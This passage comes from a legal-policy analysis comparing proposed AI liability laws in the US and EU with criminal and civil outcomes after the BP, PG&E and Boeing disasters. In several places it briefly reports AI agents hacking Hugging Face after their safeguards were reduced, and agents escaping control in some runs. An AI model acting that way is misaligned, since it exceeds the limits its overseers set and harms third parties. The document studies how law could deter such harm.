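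The bill would also let plaintiffs who have a claim recover reasonable legal fees, which would give people with small losses more reason to sue. It would bar developers from using their terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably, which would probably make OpenAI's $100 cap unenforceable for harms the bill covers.

A business that deploys someone else's system could usually leave the lawsuit if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business might have to pay the developer's share. This would partly solve the judgment-proof problem, though the business's own assets would still limit what victims could collect. It would also give businesses a reason to avoid agents from start-ups with no money.

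Developers of open models would face a greater risk of liability. The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's "substantial modification", but a change doesn't count as one if the developer authorised it or should have anticipated it. A company that publishes a model expects people to retrain it, so this exception might seldom apply.

According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before enactment. That could help families who are already considering a claim, but the article predicts objections about fairness and due process. The article also argues that calling AI systems products would defeat arguments based on Section 230, but the bill has no provision about Section 230, so developers could still raise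 it.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so reintroducing it would require a new Democratic sponsor. Another Republican might also sponsor it, since a draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains very similar claims.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill along the same lines. It would bar developers from arguing in their defense that an AI model "acted on its own", and would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to its business customers.

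### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Because it was a discussion draft, she was still inviting comments and had not formally introduced it.

*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Accounts of its scope differ. Trahan's announcement refers to harms caused by developers' agents, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a claim about hacking. Either way, the draft seems to fit the wholesaler's case better than that of the Raines, whose son was talking to a chatbot.

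The federal claim's value to the wholesaler depends on the level of fault it requires. State negligence law already lets strangers sue for damaged property, so a federal claim that also required proof of carelessness would add little unless it made carelessness easier to prove.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's directive is already law, but it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. If a developer released a chatbot in 2025 and substantially updated it in 2027, a court might have to decide which rules applied.

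Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. For AI systems, courts also consider how a product might change as it continues to learn.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data. The directive excludes property used only for business, so a European wholesaler could not recover for its spoiled food. A claim by a family like the Raines would fit the directive much better.

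The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These provisions do some of what the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have done.

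A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the most important defence for frontier developers, although member states can limit it. The test is what could have been discovered, so a developer that skipped a known safety test could not use its own ignorance as an excuse.

The directive provides only compensation, with no fines or punitive damages. It also prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract.

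### Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would create civil and criminal liability, with separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. OpenAI was both the operator and the developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to implement reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

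The rule for developers would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a case like the Hugging Face one, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the intrusion. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI acted reasonably when it reduced the models' safeguards and left them a link to outside software.

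The rule for operators is harder to interpret because it is unclear who has to be reckless. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and an instrument can't be reckless. If the operator must be reckless, a prosecutor would have to show that someone knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. That would still be much easier than proving intent. A company that knew its agents escaped in one of every 1,000 runs, and did 10,000 more runs without better protection, might well be reckless.

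The senators have also described the developer's offence in different ways. "Had reason to know" sounds like ordinary negligence. But according to MeriTalk, Hawley has said that companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion", and that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The difference matters because Murphy has talked about prison for executives, and judges often assume that Congress did not mean to imprison people for ordinary carelessness unless it says so clearly.

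The existing statute lets hacking victims bring civil suits but bars claims for negligent software design, and a developer's failure to add safeguards closely resembles negligent design. The bill would have to lift that bar before the wholesaler could use the statute to recover its $400,000. Attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

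The bill will lapse in January too, unless Congress passes it first. Hawley and Murphy are staying in the Senate and could reintroduce it.

### Other proposals for new crimes

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. The state legislature would have to enact them, and its next regular session starts in March 2027.

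It is hard to say that a chatbot has engaged in a crime, because most crimes require a guilty mind, which a chatbot doesn't have in law. The legislature could instead refer to conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, as the Illinois liability shield did. The bill would then have to specify what the company must have known or failed to do. Otherwise, a company could be guilty of a serious crime even if its staff had taken every precaution.

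Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would punish employees who release unauthorized AI systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would also make it a "crime against humanity" to deploy a model that destroys a civilian population. The offence of disabling safeguards would be easier to enforce, because prosecutors could act before anyone was hurt. It would need an exception for legitimate research, since testers sometimes have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

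None of these new crimes could apply to the Florida State University shooting or the Hugging Face intrusion, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Congress has more freedom to change civil liability for past events.

### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes an offence designed for harms that no employee intended. He is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

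- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
- the defendant had developed and deployed the system, either publicly or inside the company.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. This adapts the failure-to-prevent offence, which a company commits when someone acting for it does wrong and it lacked reasonable safeguards. Slabe's version replaces that person with an AI system.

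His model is the fraud offence in section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it. The organisation can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable. If it fails, a court can impose an unlimited fine.

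Slabe prefers a new offence to Diamantis's idea of treating an AI system like an employee, partly because the existing rules on corporate crime ignore how careful the company was. Prosecutors using Diamantis's approach would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, and investigating that might be difficult and expensive. Under a new offence, they would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system.

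Slabe also thinks damages alone are not enough. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. He considers this a rational decision for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but it meant that no court examined what OpenAI had done. A public prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim doesn't sue. After a conviction, a judge could order a company to withdraw a model or to run a compliance programme under supervision.

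Slabe doesn't propose a figure for the threshold. The offence would cover the wholesaler's case if the threshold was no higher than the wholesaler's $400,000 loss. A threshold of $500 million, like the one in SB 1047, would exclude the wholesaler and, most likely, Hugging Face.

He also gives two versions of the causal link. His list of elements requires the AI system to have caused the harm, but he later says it would be enough if the system "materially contributed" to it. That choice could decide the outcome when a chatbot has answered a gunman's questions, because the answers might have contributed to the attack even if the gunman would have carried it out without them.

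### Should the company have to prove it was careful?

Slabe's main argument for reversing the burden is that the developer has the evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell which tests it ran, what the results were or who decided to go ahead. A developer that had run no tests would have little to offer in its defence.

This gives the developer a reason to look for problems. In the earlier example of a $1 million safety test, a strictly liable developer could expect to save $1 million by skipping the test, because victims could then prove their case only 30% of the time.

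Suppose Slabe's offence existed as well, and prosecutors also proved the cause 30% of the time. The chance of an accident without testing was 1%, so a developer that skipped the test would have a 0.3% chance of conviction. If a developer that ran the test could always prove it had taken care, testing would be cheaper as long as a conviction cost more than about $333 million in fines and lost business.

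That figure is optimistic because prosecutors have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than victims face in civil cases, and may decide not to charge anyone. The proposal doesn't reverse the burden of proof on causation, so a developer could still benefit if nobody could tell which model caused the harm.

Section 199, the British model for the proposal, applies only if somebody has committed fraud, which requires dishonesty, but Slabe's offence does not require anyone to have had a guilty mind. He describes it as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, which makes it harsh.

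The table shows what would happen if juries followed each standard exactly and everyone agreed that the AI system caused the harm. It uses 95% certainty for "beyond reasonable doubt", although courts don't define that standard as a number.

| How likely the jury thinks it is that the company took reasonable care | Civil negligence suit | Crime of negligence, ordinary burden | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|
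| 3% | Liable | Guilty | Guilty |
| 40% | Liable | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 50% | Not liable | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 60% | Not liable | Not guilty | Not guilty |

When the evidence about the company's care is evenly balanced, the company would win a civil suit but lose a criminal trial. It is odd to convict a company on evidence too weak to make it pay damages. It is especially odd because Slabe values criminal law for its public condemnation, and such a conviction would mean only that the company hadn't proved its innocence.

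Slabe's claim that a responsible developer would have little to worry about is more convincing for fraud than for AI. The UK government published guidance on reasonable anti-fraud procedures before section 199 came into force, and companies had decades of experience with accounting controls. Frontier developers have few settled standards, so a careful developer could lose because the jury couldn't decide what care required. An AI offence would need similar guidance, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

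The record of a similar British offence suggests that juries take the defence seriously but don't accept just any company policy. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, rejecting its argument that its modest controls were adequate for its size.

British courts would probably accept the reversed burden. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of endangering people must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because the employer knew what precautions it had taken and, at that time, faced only a fine.

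American courts might accept it too. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, but a legislature has some freedom to decide what the elements are. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. Congress could likewise make reasonable care a defence rather than carelessness an element. But the Court warned that this freedom had limits, and a reversed burden would be harder to defend if it could send executives to prison.

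Slabe's other American precedent is weaker. He cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. But prosecutors have to prove that the failure was wilful, so the defendant does not have to disprove fault.

A milder rule could keep most of the benefit. The company would have to produce evidence of its precautions, and prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. A developer with no test records would still risk conviction, but one with good records and a disputed safety method would be acquitted if there were reasonable doubt about whether the method was inadequate.

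### The main texts compared

| | AI LEAD Act | EU directive | AI Agent Accountability Act | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general | Injured individuals | Prosecutors for crimes; attorneys general for injunctions | Prosecutors |
| Fault | Carelessness for some claims; none for strict liability | None | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers: no reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of the danger | None for the prosecutor to prove |
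| Main defence | An unforeseen modification was the sole cause | Nobody could have discovered the defect | For developers, that the safeguards were reasonable | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |
| What the court can order | Damages, injunctions and legal fees; civil penalties if the U.S. Attorney General sues | Compensation | Criminal penalties, civil liability and injunctions | Conviction, restraints on models and supervised reform |
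| Status in December 2026 | Before a Senate committee | Applies to products that reach the market after 9 December | Announced in October; not law | A published proposal |

### Federal preemption

A federal law could also affect liability by displacing state law. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These are penalties for breaking safety rules, so they would not give injured people a new claim.

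Trahan and Obernolte have narrowed the bill's effect on state law once, and Trahan is working on a version that would narrow it further. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the June draft, which then went by that name, would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years but preserved state laws that apply to everyone. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes opposition from progressives in Trahan's own state.

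The July version displaced state law only on the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. Representative Trahan's office says that this version left the states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and that the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill again so that it would displace only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

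The July version would have made federal law a ceiling for state rules on catastrophic risk, and the November version would make it a floor. If the federal law required audits every two years, Illinois could lose its annual audits under the July version but keep them under the November one. It may not always be clear which law is stricter, though. A state might require more audits than federal law does but allow more time to report an incident, and courts would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

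A statute can preempt tort claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from imposing safety "requirements" different from the federal ones on medical devices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict could impose such a requirement, so the patient could not bring his negligence and strict liability claims over a device the Food and Drug Administration had approved.

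If Congress displaced state "requirements" on catastrophic AI risk, a developer could make the same argument, that a jury can't demand more than the federal rules do. Congress could prevent this with a sentence preserving common-law claims, as Anthropic has proposed. The November rewrite would make the argument harder anyway, because a verdict that demanded more care than federal law would be more stringent, not less.

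The AI LEAD Act would also set a federal floor. It would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could adopt stronger protections. A victim could therefore have both a federal and a state claim.

### Prospects in Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will be able to hold hearings and pass bills through the House on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans, who could include Hawley.

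The president is a bigger obstacle. On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", WLRN reports. If he vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Crowell & Moring expect Democrats to press for AI legislation but consider its scope and timing uncertain. Sponsors could attach a liability rule to a bill that Trump wants to sign. In November, members of both parties were similarly trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

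Bills that criminalize a specific, visible harm seem most likely to win bipartisan support. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, which would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to his office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

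Neither example shows that Congress would criminalise a developer's careless testing. Few senators want to vote against protecting children from sexual content, and the Take It Down Act mainly punishes people who misuse images. But hacking is already a federal crime, and Trump has told prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking. Hawley and Murphy can therefore present their bill as closing a gap in an accepted law, an argument that isn't available for a broad offence like Slabe's.

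Hawley's and Blackburn's drafts show that new civil claims have some Republican support. But Republicans have usually wanted to restrict tort claims, and Krishnan reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party. Some business leaders are more open to new claims. One group, the Leadership Now Project, included AI liability rules in a plan it published after the election.

A federal law on disclosure and audits may therefore be easier to pass than either regime. Its sponsors would still have to choose between including a strong preemption clause, which might help them get Trump's signature, and keeping the support of Democrats who want to protect state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will also join the House. The agenda Crowell & Moring describes for him includes safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections, but no new right to sue.

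### Action by the states

States can change tort law without Congress, because most tort law is state law. A state legislature could make developers strictly liable for harm caused by AI agents that escape their control, or adopt the punitive damages Weil proposes, within constitutional limits. It could also create a failure-to-prevent offence for harm inside the state. One large state's law could affect a developer's precautions everywhere, since the developer can't train a separate frontier model for each state.

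The November elections made such laws more likely. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. But support for AI liability doesn't follow party lines neatly. Uthmeier, one of the most aggressive state officials, is a Republican.

Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Senator Murphy's office has announced a bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would reverse the order, although Trump could veto it.

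State attorneys general can also act without new legislation. Slabe notes that before California sued OpenAI, Alabama had subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, and 15 states had together demanded records and tighter controls. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general can bring civil suits under existing state law, but they would probably need their legislatures to create a new crime to convict a developer for an escape that nobody intended.

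## What civil and criminal cases delivered after corporate disasters

BP, PG&E and Boeing have each faced both a prosecution and civil suits over the same deaths. No frontier AI developer has yet, so these companies' cases are the best available guide to what a prosecution adds when victims can already sue.

### BP's Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months.

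BP pleaded guilty in January 2013 to 14 charges, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. It admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs of oil and gas entering the well and had negligently failed to act. It also admitted that an executive had misled Congress about the size of the leak. Prosecutors brought the manslaughter charges under a shipping statute that requires only ordinary negligence, rather than the gross negligence usually needed for manslaughter.

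BP agreed to pay $4 billion in the criminal case. *BP Slapped with Massive Fine and Pleads Guilty to 11 Felony Counts* (Ausick, 2012) reported that only $1.256 billion of that was a fine. About $2.4 billion went to restoring the coast and its wildlife, and $350 million to research and training on oil spills.

The civil cases cost BP far more. The federal government sued in December 2010 and later proved at trial that BP had been grossly negligent, which raised the maximum civil penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. BP settled with the federal government, five states and several hundred local bodies for $20.8 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* lists $5.5 billion in civil penalties, up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, and up to $5.9 billion for state and local governments' economic losses. The rest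 covered other federal and state claims. BP is paying the settlement over about 16 years, according to ECO Magazine's *Judge Finalizes $20.8 Billion Penalty for Deepwater Horizon Oil Disaster* (2016).

BP also settled with businesses and residents, at a cost it first estimated at $7.8 billion. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets people claim lost profits even if no oil has touched their property. A restaurant that lost its supply of fish could therefore recover profits that the economic loss rule would normally have barred it from claiming.

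BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter because of what the two supervisors did, but no court convicted either man of it. Prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter and the executive with obstruction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. The courts dismissed the charges under the shipping statute because it covered people who ran the vessel, not people who drilled the well, and prosecutors later dropped the other manslaughter charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation. Juries acquitted the other supervisor and the executive.

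### PG&E's Camp Fire

In November 2018, a power line owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started a fire that killed 85 people and nearly destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, but prosecutors charged no individuals. The company paid the maximum fine of $3.48 million, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*. That is about $41,000 per count. PG&E also paid the district attorney's office $500,000 and promised $15 million for local water supplies, according to Lieff Cabraser (2020), a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

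California courts can make a utility pay for fire damage caused by its equipment even if the utility was not careless. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims it thought could exceed $30 billion. In December 2019, it agreed to set up a $13.5 billion trust for the victims of this fire and several others. That was three months before the plea deal, although Sierra News Online lists the trust among the terms of the guilty plea. Half of the trust's funding was PG&E shares, and the trust has not been able to pay every approved claim in full.

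### Boeing's 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the plane's flight-control software, so the agency required less pilot training. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, not with causing the deaths.

Prosecutors filed the charge in January 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement, promising to drop it if Boeing complied with the terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: a fine of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the victims' families. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme.

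Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor. After Donald Trump returned to office, the U.S. Department of Justice stopped asking for a guilty plea. Under its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing paid a second $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million to the families, and promised to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

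Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did too little to protect passengers. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief lawyer had signed a confession. But he held that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with the prosecutor about the public interest. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot. He mainly argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him.

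Most families settled their civil claims. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger, Shikha Garg. By August 2026 another family was preparing for the third trial against Boeing over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

| | BP | PG&E | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 11 | 85 | 346 |
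| Main criminal charges | Manslaughter, obstruction of Congress, pollution | Involuntary manslaughter, unlawfully starting a fire | Conspiracy to defraud the United States |
| Result | Guilty plea | Guilty plea | Charge dismissed |
| Criminal fine | $1.256 billion | $3.48 million | $487.2 million |
| Other payments in the criminal case | $2.4 billion for restoration; $350 million for spill research and training | $15 million for water; $500,000 to the district attorney | $944.5 million to families; $1.77 billion to airlines; $455 million on Boeing's own programmes |
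| Main civil payments | $20.8 billion to governments; $7.8 billion or more to businesses and residents | $13.5 billion trust for victims of several fires | Mostly confidential settlements; one jury award above $28 million |
| Individuals convicted | Nobody of manslaughter; one supervisor of a pollution misdemeanour | None | None |
| Time from disaster to end of criminal case in trial court | 2 years 9 months | 1 year 7 months | 7 years |
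| Supervision | Five years' probation, two monitors and an auditor | Already on federal probation for an earlier crime | Two years with a consultant Boeing chose |

### Why damages exceeded fines

A legislature usually sets a maximum fine for each offence, while damages rise with each additional victim and loss. PG&E's fine would have been the same even if the fire had burned twice as many houses.

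Federal law is more flexible. A company convicted of a felony can be fined up to $500,000, twice its gain from the crime, or twice others' losses, whichever is greatest. Boeing's fine was based on its gain. Prosecutors estimated that it had saved $243.6 million on pilot training, which doubles to $487.2 million. The families who opposed the deal argued that the law allowed a larger fine. A fine based on their losses could have been much larger, but in a contested case prosecutors would have had to prove those losses to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

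The criminal cases still compensated some victims. Boeing's two funds come to about $2.7 million for each person who died, about a tenth of what the Chicago jury awarded one family. The families did not have to prove their individual losses to receive a share, and the 2025 agreement barred Boeing from using the payments to block their other claims.

Insurance is another difference between criminal penalties and civil damages. Boeing had to promise not to accept reimbursement "from any source" for its criminal penalty. Insurers can pay civil damages, though after a disaster they often cover only a fraction. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of liability insurance for the Camp Fire, roughly a tenth of what it promised the trust. In 2021, insurers for Boeing's directors agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle a shareholder suit accusing the directors of neglecting safety, and the money went to Boeing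 rather than to the families.

### How a prosecution affects a civil suit

In theory, a conviction should make a victim's suit much easier. A company found guilty at trial often can't dispute in a later civil case the facts the jury had to find to convict it, and a guilty plea can have a similar effect.

Criminal prosecution did little to help the victims in these cases. BP admitted ordinary negligence, but the higher civil penalty required gross negligence, which the government had to prove separately. PG&E had agreed on compensation before it agreed to plead guilty. Boeing was never convicted. Its 2025 agreement stops it from contradicting the facts it admitted, but in 2021 it had already accepted liability to compensate the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash.

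A prosecution can also delay a civil suit. Judges sometimes pause discovery until the criminal case ends, partly because employees who refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them may weaken their defense in the civil case. The company has no such right to refuse and must hand over its documents unless the judge has paused discovery. The delay does not have to be long. In the BP litigation, the main civil trial began only a month after the company's criminal sentencing.

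Victims have much less control over a prosecution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for some of the Boeing families, describes their challenge to the 2021 agreement. Judge O'Connor ruled in 2022 that prosecutors should have consulted the families. In 2023 an appeals court called their request for a remedy premature, and in 2026 it held that the issue no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement.

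But the families disagreed about the 2025 deal. A Boeing lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In a civil suit, each family could decide for itself whether to settle.

### Supervision after a criminal case

A criminal court can fine a company and also change how it operates. BP had to hire a drilling safety monitor, an ethics monitor, and an independent auditor. Civil settlements can include reforms too, but a company on criminal probation risks further punishment if it disobeys.

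PG&E's history shows the limits of such supervision. A federal court put the company on probation in January 2017 for crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people, and the Camp Fire started less than two years later. When the probation ended in 2022, William Alsup, the judge who supervised it, called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

Boeing's agreement gives outsiders less power. The company chooses its own consultant, who reports to the government and can recommend improvements. Judge O'Connor pointed out that the Justice Department had previously insisted on an independent monitor because it did not think Boeing could fix its culture alone.

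A conviction can also threaten a company's sales to the government. WUSF (2021) reported that a conviction would have barred Boeing, a large defence contractor, from future federal contracts, though agencies can make exceptions. After BP agreed to plead guilty, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts for about 16 months. Frontier developers that sell to the government would have a similar reason to seek a deal that avoids a conviction.

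### Do criminal penalties deter companies?

When the Macondo well blew out, a BP subsidiary was already on probation for a refinery explosion that had killed 15 people. PG&E was on probation when the Camp Fire started, and Boeing was still under its 2021 agreement with prosecutors when the panel blew off. Neither criminal penalties nor civil liability prevented these events, but three famous failures cannot show how many accidents the two regimes prevented elsewhere.

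*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies. Punitive sanctions tended to go with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. According to CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department website, the combined result for companies as a whole was not significant across ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Older and less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, which is a reason to distrust those findings.

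In *What Works?*, a later analysis, the same team (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Among approaches used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of approaches worked more reliably. The team recommends regular inspections along with education or cooperation, and thinks a mixture of measures would probably have the largest effect.

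The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of this kind, has high confidence in the 2014 review but low confidence in the 2016 one. The criminologist John Braithwaite called the 2016 team "diligent and systematic" in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), but noted that most of its tests had limitations. He is not a neutral judge, because the results support an approach to regulation he has long advocated.

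Neither review directly compares criminal with civil liability. Both define corporate crime broadly, and the 2014 review explicitly includes conduct that leads only to civil or administrative penalties. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a real effect, as with the malpractice-suit studies, so the evidence doesn't establish which kind of liability deters better.

Weak enforcement may partly explain the disappointing results. In *DPA Discounts*, Haugh and McCartney (2024) studied more than ten years of deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in foreign bribery cases and found that the penalties were consistently discounted. Large companies also seem less likely to be convicted. About 70% of the 4,946 organisations that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6% had 1,000 or more, according to Public Citizen's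 *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*. Small businesses are far more numerous, so these figures don't prove favouritism. But Public Citizen also found that 15% of the government's agreements with large companies involved repeat offenders.

### A mass killing with a model's help

Suppose a man in California uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack that kills 300 people, and he dies at the scene. A month before the attack, an employee of the developer had read his conversations and warned a vice-president that the man was planning a massacre. The vice-president left the account open and told nobody.

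The families could sue for negligence. The warning would help them show that the crime was foreseeable, though they would still have to prove a duty of care and causation. If they won an average of $10 million per death, the developer would owe $3 billion. A developer worth $200 billion could pay that, but an uninsured start-up with $100 million could give each family only about $333,000 before legal costs.

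The lawsuit could also make the warning public, unless the developer settled first. The jury might add punitive damages, but under California law the company would owe them only if a senior decision-maker had committed or approved the misconduct, and the vice-president might qualify as one.

A prosecutor would probably consider involuntary manslaughter. A company can plead guilty to causing dozens of deaths it did not intend, as PG&E did, but PG&E's own equipment started the fire. Here, the prosecutor would have to overcome the objection that the attacker chose to kill, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer's conduct was grossly careless and helped cause the deaths. There is no AI equivalent of the shipping statute that made BP easier to prosecute.

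If the court fined the developer at PG&E's rate of $41,000 per count, 300 deaths would cost it $12.3 million. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in that much in less than two hours. The vice-president would risk more, because involuntary manslaughter carries up to four years in prison in California. The case against the vice-president would be stronger in one respect than those against the BP supervisors and the Boeing pilot, because the warning was specific and one person decided to ignore it. But, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, it is unclear whether the law required anyone at the company to act.

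Federal prosecutors might have a simpler case if the developer had lied to the government. If it had told a federal agency that it closed the accounts of users who planned violence, knowing that it often didn't, prosecutors could charge it with fraud or making false statements, much as they charged Boeing. The case would probably end in an agreement that required new procedures for handling warnings and gave an outsider some power to check them. If the outsider was independent, that agreement would protect future victims better than a small fine.

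The two cases could also interfere with each other. The vice-president might refuse to testify in the families' suit until the criminal case ended, and Boeing's criminal case took seven years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

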